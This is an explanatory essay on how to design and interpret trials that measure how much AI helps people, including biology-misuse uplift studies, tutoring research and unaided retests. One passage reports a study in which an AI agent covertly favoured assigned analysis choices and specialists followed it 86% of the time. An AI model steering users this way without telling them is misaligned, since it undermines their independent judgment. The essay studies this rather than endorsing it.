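Other students avoid help they need. Aleven's research on the geometry tutor classed 72% of students' actions as unproductive use of help, a broad category that includes avoiding hints as well as abusing them. Avoidance is harder to identify in a log, because researchers have to infer that a student needed help from signs such as repeated errors without a request for a hint. A long pause is also ambiguous, because the student may be working out the next step or talking to a neighbour.

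Even a click through to the last hint can be ambiguous. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) used logs from the geometry tutor to study whether students treat that hint as a worked example and explain it to themselves. A student who does this and one who copies the answer may click the same buttons. The time they spend on the hint before their next action is a clue to which they did, but the log doesn't record what they were thinking.

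People who use chatbots may have the same habits. A novice who asks for complete instructions and copies them resembles a student who clicks through to the last hint. The 40% of Active Site's AI arm who apparently never uploaded an image resemble students who avoid help. These analogies are untested, because the tutoring studies covered students using prepared hints, not novices working with a chatbot.

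The analogy also fails for copying, because the last hint in a tutor is normally correct but a chatbot's answer may be wrong. Copying a correct answer raises a novice's score, whereas following incorrect advice in the cloning task could ruin the rest of the work. Deferring to the AI can therefore raise or lower measured uplift, depending on how often it is right about that step.

Conversation logs are also less complete evidence than tutor logs. They record what a novice asked and what the model replied, but not what the novice then did at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues could separate the 29 people with a workable selection and method from the 56 in the original count only because participants had also kept notebooks.

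## Choosing what to compare the AI with

Research on computer tutors shows how much an effect size can depend on the comparison group. In VanLehn's review, step-based tutors had an average effect of 0.76 compared with "no tutoring", where students studied the same content without a tutor. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of intelligent tutoring systems on K–12 students' mathematical learning* (2013), by Saiying Steenbergen-Hu and Harris Cooper, combined results from 34 samples of school pupils. Most of the studies compared a tutoring system with ordinary mathematics lessons, and the average effect was only 0.01 to 0.09, depending on the method of analysis. An effect of 0.09 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

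The choice of comparison alone could produce a gap like this. Suppose reading a textbook chapter raises test scores by 10 points, ordinary lessons raise them by 16 and a computer tutor raises them by 17, with a standard deviation of 9. The tutor's effect size is (17 − 10)/9, or 0.78, compared with reading, but only (17 − 16)/9, or 0.11, compared with lessons.

The choice of comparison probably explains only part of the difference between the two reviews' results. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found smaller effects in studies that lasted a school year or longer than in shorter ones. The two reviews also covered different students, subjects and tests.

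An AI tutor can look harmful when compared with ordinary teaching. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, discusses a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the course's online learning system by 0.90. The researchers suggest that the tutor may have displaced existing learning activities, an effect that a comparison with students who had no course could not have revealed.

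### What each comparison measures

Researchers can compare people who have an AI with several other groups, or with the AI itself.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| People with today's internet but no AI | What AI adds to other current tools |
| People with the internet of an earlier year | What all technology since then has added, including AI |
| People with an older AI model | What the newer model adds for people who already have AI |
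| Experts | How close novices with AI come to trained people |
| The AI alone | What the person adds to the AI |

Most of the biology trials used the first comparison, but researchers define "internet only" differently. Paskov and colleagues found that some limit the control arm to basic search, while others let it use different software or consult human experts. An AI will usually seem less helpful when compared with an expert adviser than with a search engine. One researcher they interviewed pointed out that programmers already had software that completed lines of code before Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, so a study of Copilot measures its advantage over those earlier tools.

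Comparing an AI with an earlier baseline, such as the internet of 2022, is useful because small improvements can add up. Suppose 10 in 100 beginners could bake a good loaf with the internet of 2022, and four successive chatbots raise the number to 13, 16, 19 and 22. Each chatbot gives an uplift of three percentage points over what came before it, but the fourth gives 12 points over the internet of 2022. One interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem, because changes in the reference point can hide a large rise in what people can do. None of the trials described so far gave its control arm an internet frozen at an earlier date. Blocking chatbots and AI summaries comes fairly close to recreating the internet of 2022, although pages written since then remain.

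Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release the fourth chatbot may want to know how much it adds when the third is already available. A government planning for what untrained people can now do needs the total, and would underestimate their abilities if it used the smaller figure.

Comparisons with experts are harder to make fair, because researchers can't randomly assign people to be experts. Experts and novices may also differ in age, motivation and the time they are willing to give. In the trial on computer-based biology tests, for example, the experts had much less time per question than the novices.

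Researchers can compare people with the AI alone even on some physical tasks, if the AI can control a machine. In Anthropic's Project Fetch, volunteers tried to get a robot to retrieve a beach ball, and Claude later attempted the same work by itself. Claude steered the robot to the far side of the ball, where the robot could have pushed it back. But Claude controlled the robot poorly and, like the volunteers, failed to retrieve the ball autonomously. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience succeeded. This second phase measured what Claude could do without a person, so it doesn't show how much Claude helps people.

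The resources that both arms receive also affect the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, and includes some preliminary advice on uplift studies. It describes a choice between giving participants a clear protocol, which focuses the study on hands-on skill, and giving them a goal with few instructions. If everyone gets a protocol, an AI that is good at finding and explaining protocols can add little. The Active Site trial gave participants no instructions, so its results include any help that AI gave with planning.

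### A newer model against an older one

Comparing two models avoids the growing problem that many people who use AI at work no longer want to do without it. METR (2026) encountered this when it repeated a study of experienced software developers. In the first study, in early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The second study began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks that 57 developers submitted from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

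This time, more developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to do so. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI would have saved the most time. With AI, the ten developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger.

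METR listed several possible changes to the design, including going back to giving everyone the same task, which would stop participants from withholding the tasks that suit AI best. Unless both arms have AI, people may still refuse to join because they could lose access to it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that compared two AI models by randomly assigning participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the performance reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

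A speed-up can be much larger than the difference in final results. Suppose the script originally takes 100 minutes to run. People with the older model might get it down to 40 minutes after eight hours of work. People with the newer model might get it down to 40 minutes after 4.4 hours, then find only a few more improvements and finish at 38. The second group reached 40 minutes 1.8 times as fast, but their finished script is only 5% faster.

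The pilot also gives no estimate of how much either model helps compared with having no AI. Multiplying 1.8 by a figure for Opus 4.6 from another study would be risky because the tasks and participants would differ, which is also why subtracting effect sizes misled in VanLehn's data. METR's participants were researchers, not novices. Novices might gain more from a newer model if it handles vague requests better, or less if they can't judge its output.

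### Keeping AI out of the control arm

If the control arm is supposed to have no AI, researchers have to keep participants from using the AI that is now part of many ordinary tools. A baker in the control arm who searches for "why is my sourdough flat" may see an AI-written answer above the search results. In the trial on computer-based biology tests, the researchers barred the control arm from using AI search summaries. Web pages written with AI are much harder to identify and remove.

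AI summaries in search results belong in the control arm if the trial is meant to measure what a chatbot adds to the internet people actually use. If it is meant to measure what AI adds in total, the summaries make the measured uplift too small, because the control group also gets help from AI. Blocking the summaries avoids this problem, but leaves participants with a version of the internet that few people outside the trial still use.

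Participants can also use AI when nobody is watching. Active Site blocked AI tools in its laboratory, but the trial lasted eight weeks and people went home between sessions. A few people in its control group reported using AI during the study. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects cheating to be a bigger problem in these studies than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug.

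A trial can miss much of an AI's effect if even a minority of the control arm secretly uses it. Suppose the AI doubles the number of bakers who make a good loaf from 10 to 20 in every 100. In a control arm of 100, 20 of the keenest bakers secretly use the AI, and eight of them succeed instead of four. Six of the other 80 succeed, as they would have anyway. The control arm therefore has 14 successes instead of 10, and the measured uplift falls from ten percentage points to six.

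The practitioners suggested restricted laptops, network blocks and monitoring for AI use. They also suggested an "amnesty" after the study, when participants could admit to using AI without penalty. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds activity logs and screen recordings. These methods work best in a short, supervised session, since a restricted laptop doesn't stop anyone from using a phone at home. But a short session is a poor test of a procedure that takes weeks, and close surveillance may change how people work.

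Incentives involve a similar compromise. A bonus for success makes participants try harder, as someone with a real goal would, but it also gives participants in the control arm a reason to cheat. Flat hourly pay reduces that temptation, but participants try somewhat less hard.

AI can also influence the control arm indirectly, through spillover, when someone with access passes on a useful answer to someone without it. Researchers can keep the arms apart by scheduling them at different times, or they can assign whole teams or classes to an arm so that people who talk to each other have the same tools. Assigning whole groups lets people cooperate as they normally would, but members of a team tend to have similar results, so ten teams of five usually provide less information than 50 people working separately.

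### Models that change during a trial

AI companies often update their models without telling researchers, whereas drug companies don't normally alter a pill halfway through a trial. One practitioner interviewed was planning a cybersecurity study around publicly available models that could run code and install software tools. The models later began to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The practitioner warned that an unnoticed update like this would mean "comparing apples and oranges" in a study lasting three months.

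The damage from a mid-study model update depends on who receives it and when. If everyone in the AI arm gets it on the same day, the comparison with the control arm is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing service instead of one model. If some participants have the old version while others have the new one, differences among them may come from the software. For example, if later participants did better, a researcher can't tell whether they were more able or had a better model.

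*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the whole study. Researchers usually need the AI company's cooperation to do this. A fixed version also becomes less like the service the public uses, and it may be out of date by the time the results appear. Active Site instead let participants use new models as companies released them. This was closer to how people normally use AI, but the results can't be attributed to any one model.

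Safety filters and other settings are also part of what participants receive. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, for example, only the experts used a less restricted version of GPT-4. For benchmark tests, McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to report the exact model version and the safety measures active during testing. The same details would help readers of an uplift study.

### Training, morale and expectations

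Sometimes the AI arm receives something besides the AI, such as a course on how to use it. Any advantage could then come from the course, the AI or the two together. Active Site avoided this by training everyone before assigning them to arms, even though the control arm then couldn't use what it had learned about language models.

Training also changes which people the result applies to. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice who has never used generative AI may gain little from it, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another distinguished how well people can use AI for a task now from how well they could use the same model after a few years of practice. Someone studying misuse may care more about the later ability, because a model released today can remain available for years. Training participants gives a slightly better indication of that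 ability, but makes them less typical of people new to AI.

Instead of training everyone, researchers can measure participants' skill with AI beforehand and balance it across the arms. Participants then use AI as they normally would, but the study doesn't show what more practised users could achieve. A third option is to recruit only people who already use AI well, which limits the conclusions to people like them.

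Members of the control arm may also change their behaviour because they know that others have the AI. Some become discouraged and stop trying (resentful demoralisation), which makes the AI look more helpful than it is. Others work harder to prove that they don't need it (compensatory rivalry), which makes it look less helpful than it is.

Some of METR's developers were discouraged by having to work without AI and were less likely to finish those tasks. One finished none of them, and another compared working the old way to trying "to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. A study that measures how long completed tasks take leaves unfinished tasks out of its average, so if developers abandon the tasks that are slowest without AI, working without AI will look faster than it is. But in a study that scores success or failure, people who give up count as failures, so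 discouragement would make the AI look better.

Discouragement may be less of a problem for novices, who have no established way of doing the task with AI. In the Active Site trial, both arms reported similar effort and frustration. Researchers can also record how long people spend working, but adjusting the results for it can be a mistake. An AI may help by keeping people from giving up, and the adjustment would leave that benefit out of the measured effect.

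In a drug trial, a placebo controls for patients' expectations because they don't know whether they have the real pill, but people know whether they are talking to a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control arm a placeholder, meaning the same screen layout with the AI features disabled. This keeps researchers from mistaking the benefit of a better interface for the benefit of the AI. Participants in the control arm can still tell that they have no AI, so their expectations may differ from those of the group that has it.

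In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people in the AI arm practised fractions with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the second, the control arm had a matching sidebar, which was something close to a placeholder. On a later test without AI, the AI arm did worse by 0.42 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.19 in the second. The difference between the two arms' screens may have exaggerated the first result. But the second experiment also used a preliminary test to filter participants by ability, so it's impossible to say how much of the drop from 0.42 to 0.19 was due to the sidebar.

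Researchers can hide from participants which condition they've been assigned if everyone has an AI and only its behaviour varies. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 specialists in causal inference an AI agent to help them analyse data and make a policy recommendation. At several points there were two defensible choices, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. Participants didn't know that the agent had an assigned preference, and on decisions about the analysis they chose the option it favoured 86% of the time. This design can show how an AI influences people who use it, but it can't measure uplift over having no AI because everyone in the study had one.

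It is also debatable whether expectations are a flaw, since people who try harder because they believe an AI can help them may do the same outside the trial. To measure the model's contribution alone, researchers should try to remove the effect of expectations. If they want to predict what happens when people get access, they may prefer to keep it. Paskov and colleagues treat the choice as depending on the study's purpose.

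### Where the advice conflicts

The clearest disagreement is about what to do with people in the control arm who used AI. Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested removing them from the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes the main analysis a comparison of everyone assigned to each arm, and allows exclusions only under rules registered in advance.

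The bakers example shows why removing cheaters is risky. Without the 20 keen bakers who cheated, the control arm has six successes among 80 people, or 7.5%. The AI arm still has 20 successes among 100, so the measured uplift is 12.5 points, when the true uplift is 10. Removing the cheaters turns an underestimate into an overestimate because they were better bakers than the rest.

The guidelines suggest a second analysis that estimates the effect on people who follow their assignment. In the example, everyone in the AI arm used the AI and so did 20% of the control arm, a difference of 80 percentage points. Dividing the six-point difference in success by 0.8 gives 7.5 points. This is the true effect on the 80 bakers who wouldn't cheat, because the AI would raise their successes from six to 12. It is smaller than the ten-point average effect on everyone because the keen bakers benefited more.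 Researchers also need to know how many people cheated, which participants may not admit.

A second conflict is over how far to standardise the control condition. The practitioners favoured agreed sets of control conditions for common settings, such as academic research, so that readers could compare studies. The guidelines let researchers choose the control if they justify it, but require everything except AI access to be the same in both arms. McCaslin and colleagues think there may be no single best task design for every study, and ask researchers to disclose how and why they made their choices. A standard control would make trends easier to follow, but it would become less realistic as ordinary tools changed. Updating it would make it realistic again but bring back the "boiling frog" problem.

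None of this advice comes from experiments that tested one remedy against another. Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 experts and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked at an AI company. Their guidelines draw on established methods from medicine and the social sciences, but nobody has tested whether following the whole set improves studies of AI. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed a few practitioners for their notes on uplift studies, which they describe as preliminary.

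Of the remedies, clearer reporting reduces realism the least, because it changes nothing for participants. One practitioner complained that AI companies' model reports often omit whether people had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan. Some details must stay private for security reasons, but the comparison group rarely needs to. The guidelines propose that researchers state each finding together with the population, task, type of AI access, comparison, effect size and study period. For Active Site's cell culture task, this would read: access to mid-2025 models raised novices' success rate by an estimated 13.5 percentage points over eight weeks, compared with internet access without AI, and the 95% interval for the risk ratio was 0.97 to 1.62.

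## Testing people after the AI is taken away

What people can do with an AI may differ from what they can do later without it. In 1991, the education researchers Gavriel Salomon, David Perkins and Tamar Globerson distinguished effects *with* a technology, which are changes in what people achieve while they use it, from effects *of* a technology, which are changes that remain in the person afterwards. Getting a long division right on a calculator is an effect with the calculator, and becoming better or worse at dividing on paper is an effect of it.

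Most trials measure uplift while participants have AI. To measure its effect after they lose access, researchers need to test them without it. Both arms have to take this test, because people improve with practice even without help. Suppose each arm has 100 beginners, and 20 bake a good loaf with AI while 10 do so without it. A month later, nobody has AI, and 12 succeed in the AI arm and 14 in the control arm. AI raised the success rate by ten percentage points while people had it, but lowered it by two points on the later test. A researcher who retested only the AI arm might have compared its 12 successes with the control arm's original 10 and concluded that AI had a small lasting benefit.

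### The stages of a tutoring experiment

Tutoring researchers have a standard experiment for testing whether a good score reflects lasting skill or something else. The full version has the five parts below, though many studies leave some out.

| Stage | What participants do | Explanation it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretest | Try the task before anyone helps them | One group was better from the start |
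| Practice | Work with the help their arm provides | None, because these scores include the help |
| Unaided test | Work alone straight after practice | The help did the work |
| Delayed test | Work alone days or weeks later | The material was only fresh in their minds |
| Transfer test | Work alone on different problems | They had memorised the practised answers |

Random assignment makes the arms similar on average, so in a randomised trial the pretest mainly detects chance differences between them and makes the estimate more precise. The pretest matters much more when participants choose how much help to get. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a study in which people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase when they could ask an AI for help. In the last phase, people who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86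 for people who hadn't. Those who asked may have been weaker solvers to begin with, so the researchers also modelled each person's initial ability. People's scores while using AI overestimated how well they did afterwards.

A delayed test can change the size of a result considerably. *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (Olney, D’Mello and colleagues, 2025) reports a nine-week 2011 study of 34 biology pupils at an American high school. The pupils alternated each week between Guru, a conversational computer tutor, and a human tutor who knew biology but was not an expert at tutoring. Before and after each 35-minute session, they took a 12-question test. Half the questions were on the tutored topic and half, for comparison, were on a topic they had covered only in class. Every third week they took a longer test on all the recent topics.

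| Compared with class only | Straight after tutoring | One to two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Computer tutor | *d* = 0.71 | *d* = 0.36 |
| Human tutor | *d* = 0.66 | *d* = 0.39 |

An average pupil would have risen from the 50th percentile to the 76th on a test straight after a session with Guru, but only to the 64th on the delayed test. If the researchers had tested pupils only on the day of the tutoring, they would have reported an effect about twice as large.

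Forgetting may not explain the whole drop. Half the questions on the delayed test were new, so some pupils may have remembered the answers they had practised but been unable to apply the ideas to the new ones. The tutoring was also added to ordinary lessons and compared with no extra study, so another 35 minutes with the textbook might have produced part of the same benefit.

### How closely the test matches the lesson

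The content of the test can matter even more than its timing. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) combined 50 evaluations that compared computer tutors with conventional teaching. The median effect size was 0.66, but the average depended heavily on who wrote the test.

| Type of test | Evaluations | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Local (developed for the study or course) | 38 | 0.73 |
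| Both local and standardised | 3 | 0.45 |
| Standardised | 9 | 0.13 |

An effect of 0.73 moves an average student from the 50th percentile to the 77th, and an effect of 0.13 only to the 55th. The table alone isn't enough to establish that the tests caused the difference, because the evaluations with standardised tests were mostly large studies of school mathematics that used one program, Cognitive Tutor. The subject, the program or the study size could also be responsible.

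Studies that gave the same students both local and standardised tests are better evidence. In a 1997 evaluation of an algebra tutor, the effect was 0.99 on local problem-solving tests and 0.36 on standardised multiple-choice tests. Across 15 evaluations of Cognitive Tutor and its earlier versions, Kulik and Fletcher found an average effect of 0.76 on local tests and 0.12 on standardised ones.

The smaller number shouldn't be treated as the true one. Kulik and Fletcher excluded evaluations whose tests reused questions from the lessons, so memorised answers probably don't explain the larger effects. The local tests asked students to solve problems, the skill the tutors were meant to teach, while the standardised tests mostly asked them to recognise a correct answer. A broad test can miss a skill people really have, although one that closely follows the lessons can exaggerate how much they have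 learned in general.

Researchers can test whether people have learned a practical procedure by having them carry it out. The US Navy did this with the Digital Tutor, a program that teaches sailors to maintain computer systems. In one evaluation, 12 sailors spent 16 weeks with the tutor and 12 others spent 35 weeks in a classroom course. Their tests included handling real requests for technical help in teams of three. Across all the tests, the average effect size was 3.18, the largest in Kulik and Fletcher's review. The sample was tiny, but the tutored sailors had shown that they could both answer questions about the job and do it.

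### Trials in which AI users did worse alone

Several AI trials have added an unaided test. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports one with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The trial used GPT-4, now an old model. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three arms for four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without any help.

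During practice, the control arm had textbooks and notes. The other two arms also had a chatbot, either a plain one or one told to give hints instead of answers. Teachers had supplied the hint-giving version with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The table shows the control arm's average marks and the marks that the estimated effects imply for the other two arms.

| Arm | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
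|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. The hint-giving version more than doubled practice marks and had no detectable effect on exam marks. Each exam problem was very similar to one the pupils had just practised, so the pupils with the plain chatbot did worse even on familiar material. These pupils didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving version thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

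Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the plain chatbot as a crutch. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" But GPT-4 gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so its mistakes could also have misled them. To separate the two explanations, the researchers checked whether pupils did worse on exam problems when GPT-4 tended to get the matching practice problem wrong. GPT-4's errors greatly reduced practice marks but had much less effect on exam marks. This supports the crutch explanation, though not strongly, because the estimated exam loss on problems where GPT-4 made no errors was only 3.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

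The trial can't show that hints alone prevented the harm, because the hint-giving chatbot also had the correct solutions. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would probably raise practice marks with a plain chatbot and would also make copying its answers more tempting.

Adults learning a tool for work can also learn less when AI helps them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial for Anthropic in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

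The AI arm was not significantly faster, though all 26 of its members finished both tasks, compared with 22 of 26 in the control arm. On the quiz, the AI arm averaged 50% and the control arm 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The effect size was 0.738 in favour of the control arm. The gap between the two averages is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the control arm's score, though news reports often describe the AI arm's score as 17% lower. Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points.

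The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, much like the students whose spreadsheet tutor let them find their own mistakes. The quiz didn't include writing code, so it tested whether people understood Trio but not whether they could repeat the tasks alone.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Twelve people asked it to explain concepts or code, and every subgroup of them averaged at least 65% on the quiz. Another 12 relied on it to write or fix their code, and every subgroup of them averaged below 40%. The four who delegated everything finished fastest, in about 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39%. People chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were keener to learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects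 on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews such trials, reports a similar pattern across trials with 1,222 participants, where the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

An unaided test also needs supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the control group used AI. In the second, about a quarter used it despite explicit warnings, and participants also used it for the quiz. They then moved to a different recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens. Without this check, some quiz scores would have reflected help from AI rather than the participant's own skill.

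### Trials in which AI users did no worse, or better

Other trials found that people did about as well as the control arm after losing the AI. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied 573 management consultants, most of whom had no coding experience. The AI arm received ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in using it. The control arm received training in public resources common in data science, such as the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Each person then had 90 minutes for each of two data science tasks, designed so that ChatGPT couldn't solve them by itself.

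The consultants with AI scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Afterwards, the researchers found no evidence that these consultants could answer technical questions without ChatGPT any better than the control arm could. They were also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it. The study found a large effect with the technology and no clear effect of it, which is almost exactly the distinction Salomon, Perkins and Globerson drew.

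IT apprentices in Germany gained even more while they had AI, and showed no measurable loss of understanding when tested without it. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues randomly gave 673 final-year apprentices either ChatGPT or no internet access. Everyone attempted one task from the apprenticeship curriculum and two that went beyond it. AI raised scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, roughly doubling performance. After each task, the apprentices answered four questions about the material without AI. Those who had used it understood the material at least as well as the control group, and better on several tasks.

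Because these questions came straight after each task, they measured immediate understanding and not what the apprentices would remember a week later. A trial by Contractor and Reyes did include a delayed test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that 211 people in the trial took supervised tests without AI, and those who had studied with an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. Most of that gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once the assistant was taken away.

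Google's much longer study, *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026), followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for about three months. The fullest available description of its design is a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 90 lawyers to use an AI drafting tool and 43 to continue with their usual legal software. The lawyers drafted part of a patent for a fictional product after about 10 days and again after about 90, and the AI group could use the tool both times. At the end, both groups also worked without AI to correct a draft full of errors. Lawyers from a separate firm graded the work without knowing who had used the tool.

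The AI arm's drafts were better by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. The unaided task was partly a test of transfer, because it involved correcting a draft rather than writing one. The AI arm led on that task by 0.32, according to the newsletter The Signal. Among lawyers with at least seven years' experience, the lead was 0.45. Less experienced lawyers showed no average gain, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that AI use produced more high scores and more low scores among them.

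The data are too thin to establish the economist David Autor's claim, reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that only people who already had "foundational mental models" could improve their underlying skills. Only 24 junior lawyers took the unaided test, seven of them in the control arm. In a simple comparison between groups of 17 and seven, the 95% interval extends about 0.9 standard deviations in each direction, so the juniors could have gained as much as the seniors or lost a great deal. The result for seniors is more informative because it comes from 67 people.

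Only 91 of the trial's 133 lawyers completed the unaided task, although losses were similar in both arms, according to Park's figures. Google paid for the study, supplied the tool and employed all the authors except Autor, and the participating firms drafted patents for Google. Because the grading was blind, these interests are less likely to have influenced the scores.

### Why the results differ

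The trials gave their control arms different resources and asked different things of people afterwards.

| Trial | What the control arm had | Use of AI before the test | Unaided test | AI arm's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Textbook and notes | Practice in four 90-minute sessions | Exam on similar problems | Worse with plain chatbot, no difference with hints |
| Shen and Tamkin | Task instructions and examples | Up to 35 minutes | Quiz on concepts, reading code and finding errors | Worse |
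| Wiles and colleagues | Training in public resources | Two 90-minute tasks | Technical questions | No evidence of a gain |
| Brosch and colleagues | No internet | Three tasks | Questions after each task | No loss, some gains |
| Autor and colleagues | Usual legal software | About 90 days | Correcting a flawed draft | Better on average, but no average gain for juniors |

As with computer tutors, much of the difference probably comes from how much the control group learned. The Turkish pupils had just had a lesson on the topic, so practising with a textbook was useful, and a chatbot that supplied answers took away some of that practice. The German apprentices in the control group faced tasks beyond their training without internet access. AI made apprentices more likely to submit an answer, especially on the tasks that people without it found hardest, and someone who gives up on a task has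 little chance to learn from it.

This is a version of the assistance dilemma, in which help can either replace useful effort or get people past a point where they would otherwise get stuck. The patent lawyers' results don't fit this account neatly, since the experienced lawyers needed the least help and seem to have learned the most. They may have learned by judging the AI's suggestions, which would require knowledge beginners lack.

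How people use the AI also depends on what researchers ask them to do. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, which gave them a good reason to let the assistant write the code. People studying for a test have a reason to ask for explanations. Lawyers who use a tool for three months on real work also have time to find out where it fails, unlike a programmer with 35 minutes.

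The tests also differ, and Kulik and Fletcher's results show how much that can matter. Four questions about a task someone has just finished are easier to answer from short-term memory than an exam that requires new solutions. None of the trials in the table retested people after a further period without AI. In the longest, the lawyers had access to AI for about 90 days and then took the unaided test, so the result shows what they had learned by then but not how long they would retain it.

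### When lasting skill matters for risk

An unaided test measures what people could do if they lost the AI. For many estimates of misuse, how much the AI helps people while they have it matters more, because someone who means harm can usually keep using it. The consultants produced much better code with the AI but learned nothing measurable from it. Someone who scores poorly unaided may therefore still do well with the AI.

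The skill people gain from using an AI matters if they later lose access to it. A company might close a user's account or add safeguards that make its model refuse certain requests. Either step can end that AI's help, but the user keeps what they have already learned. Scores from people who still have the AI can't show how well they would do without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI and still differ in the skill they have acquired. The difference between assisted performance and lasting skill matters less when people can download a model and run it on their own computers, because no company can then withdraw it.

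What novices have learned also matters if the task changes. They may reach a step where the AI is wrong, or where the equipment differs from what the AI describes. Someone who has learned the principles is more likely to notice and ask a better question, so learning from the AI in one attempt can make it more helpful in the next. Using AI can also make it less helpful later. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers who used AI fell furthest behind in finding errors, the skill they would need to catch an AI's mistakes. A trial of people's first attempts doesn't show which will happen as they gain experience.

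Neither of the two hands-on biology trials, Active Site's and the Los Alamos pilot, reports a test of participants after the AI was taken away. Nobody knows how many of the people who succeeded at cell culture with AI in Active Site's trial could have repeated it without a chatbot. They may have kept more of the skill than the office workers and pupils in the other trials, because they had to practise every movement by hand. They may also have come to depend on the chatbot to work out why their cells were dying. Tests taken at a desk can't show which is more likely.

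## Sample size and rare success

Only nine of the 153 people in the Active Site trial completed all three core tasks, so one or two more finishers in either arm would have changed the result noticeably. This problem is hard to avoid when researchers score whole procedures, because some people drop out at every step.

### Why few people finish a long procedure

Suppose a bread recipe has five steps, and 60% of the beginners who reach each step pass it. About 8% (0.6⁵) would finish. The table shows how many of 75 beginners would remain after each step at this pass rate, and if an AI raised the rate at every step to 65% or 70%.

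| Remaining after | 60% pass each step | 65% pass each step | 70% pass each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 45 | 49 | 53 |
| Step 2 | 27 | 32 | 37 |
| Step 3 | 16 | 21 | 26 |
| Step 4 | 10 | 13 | 18 |
| Step 5 | 6 | 9 | 13 |

Adding five percentage points to the success rate at every step raises the final success rate from 7.8% to 11.6%, an increase of about half. But in a trial with 75 people per arm, that is only nine finishers against six. If the AI made no difference, the arms would still differ by three or more finishers by chance in over 40% of such trials. Adding ten points at every step more than doubles the final success rate, but a trial of this size still has only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

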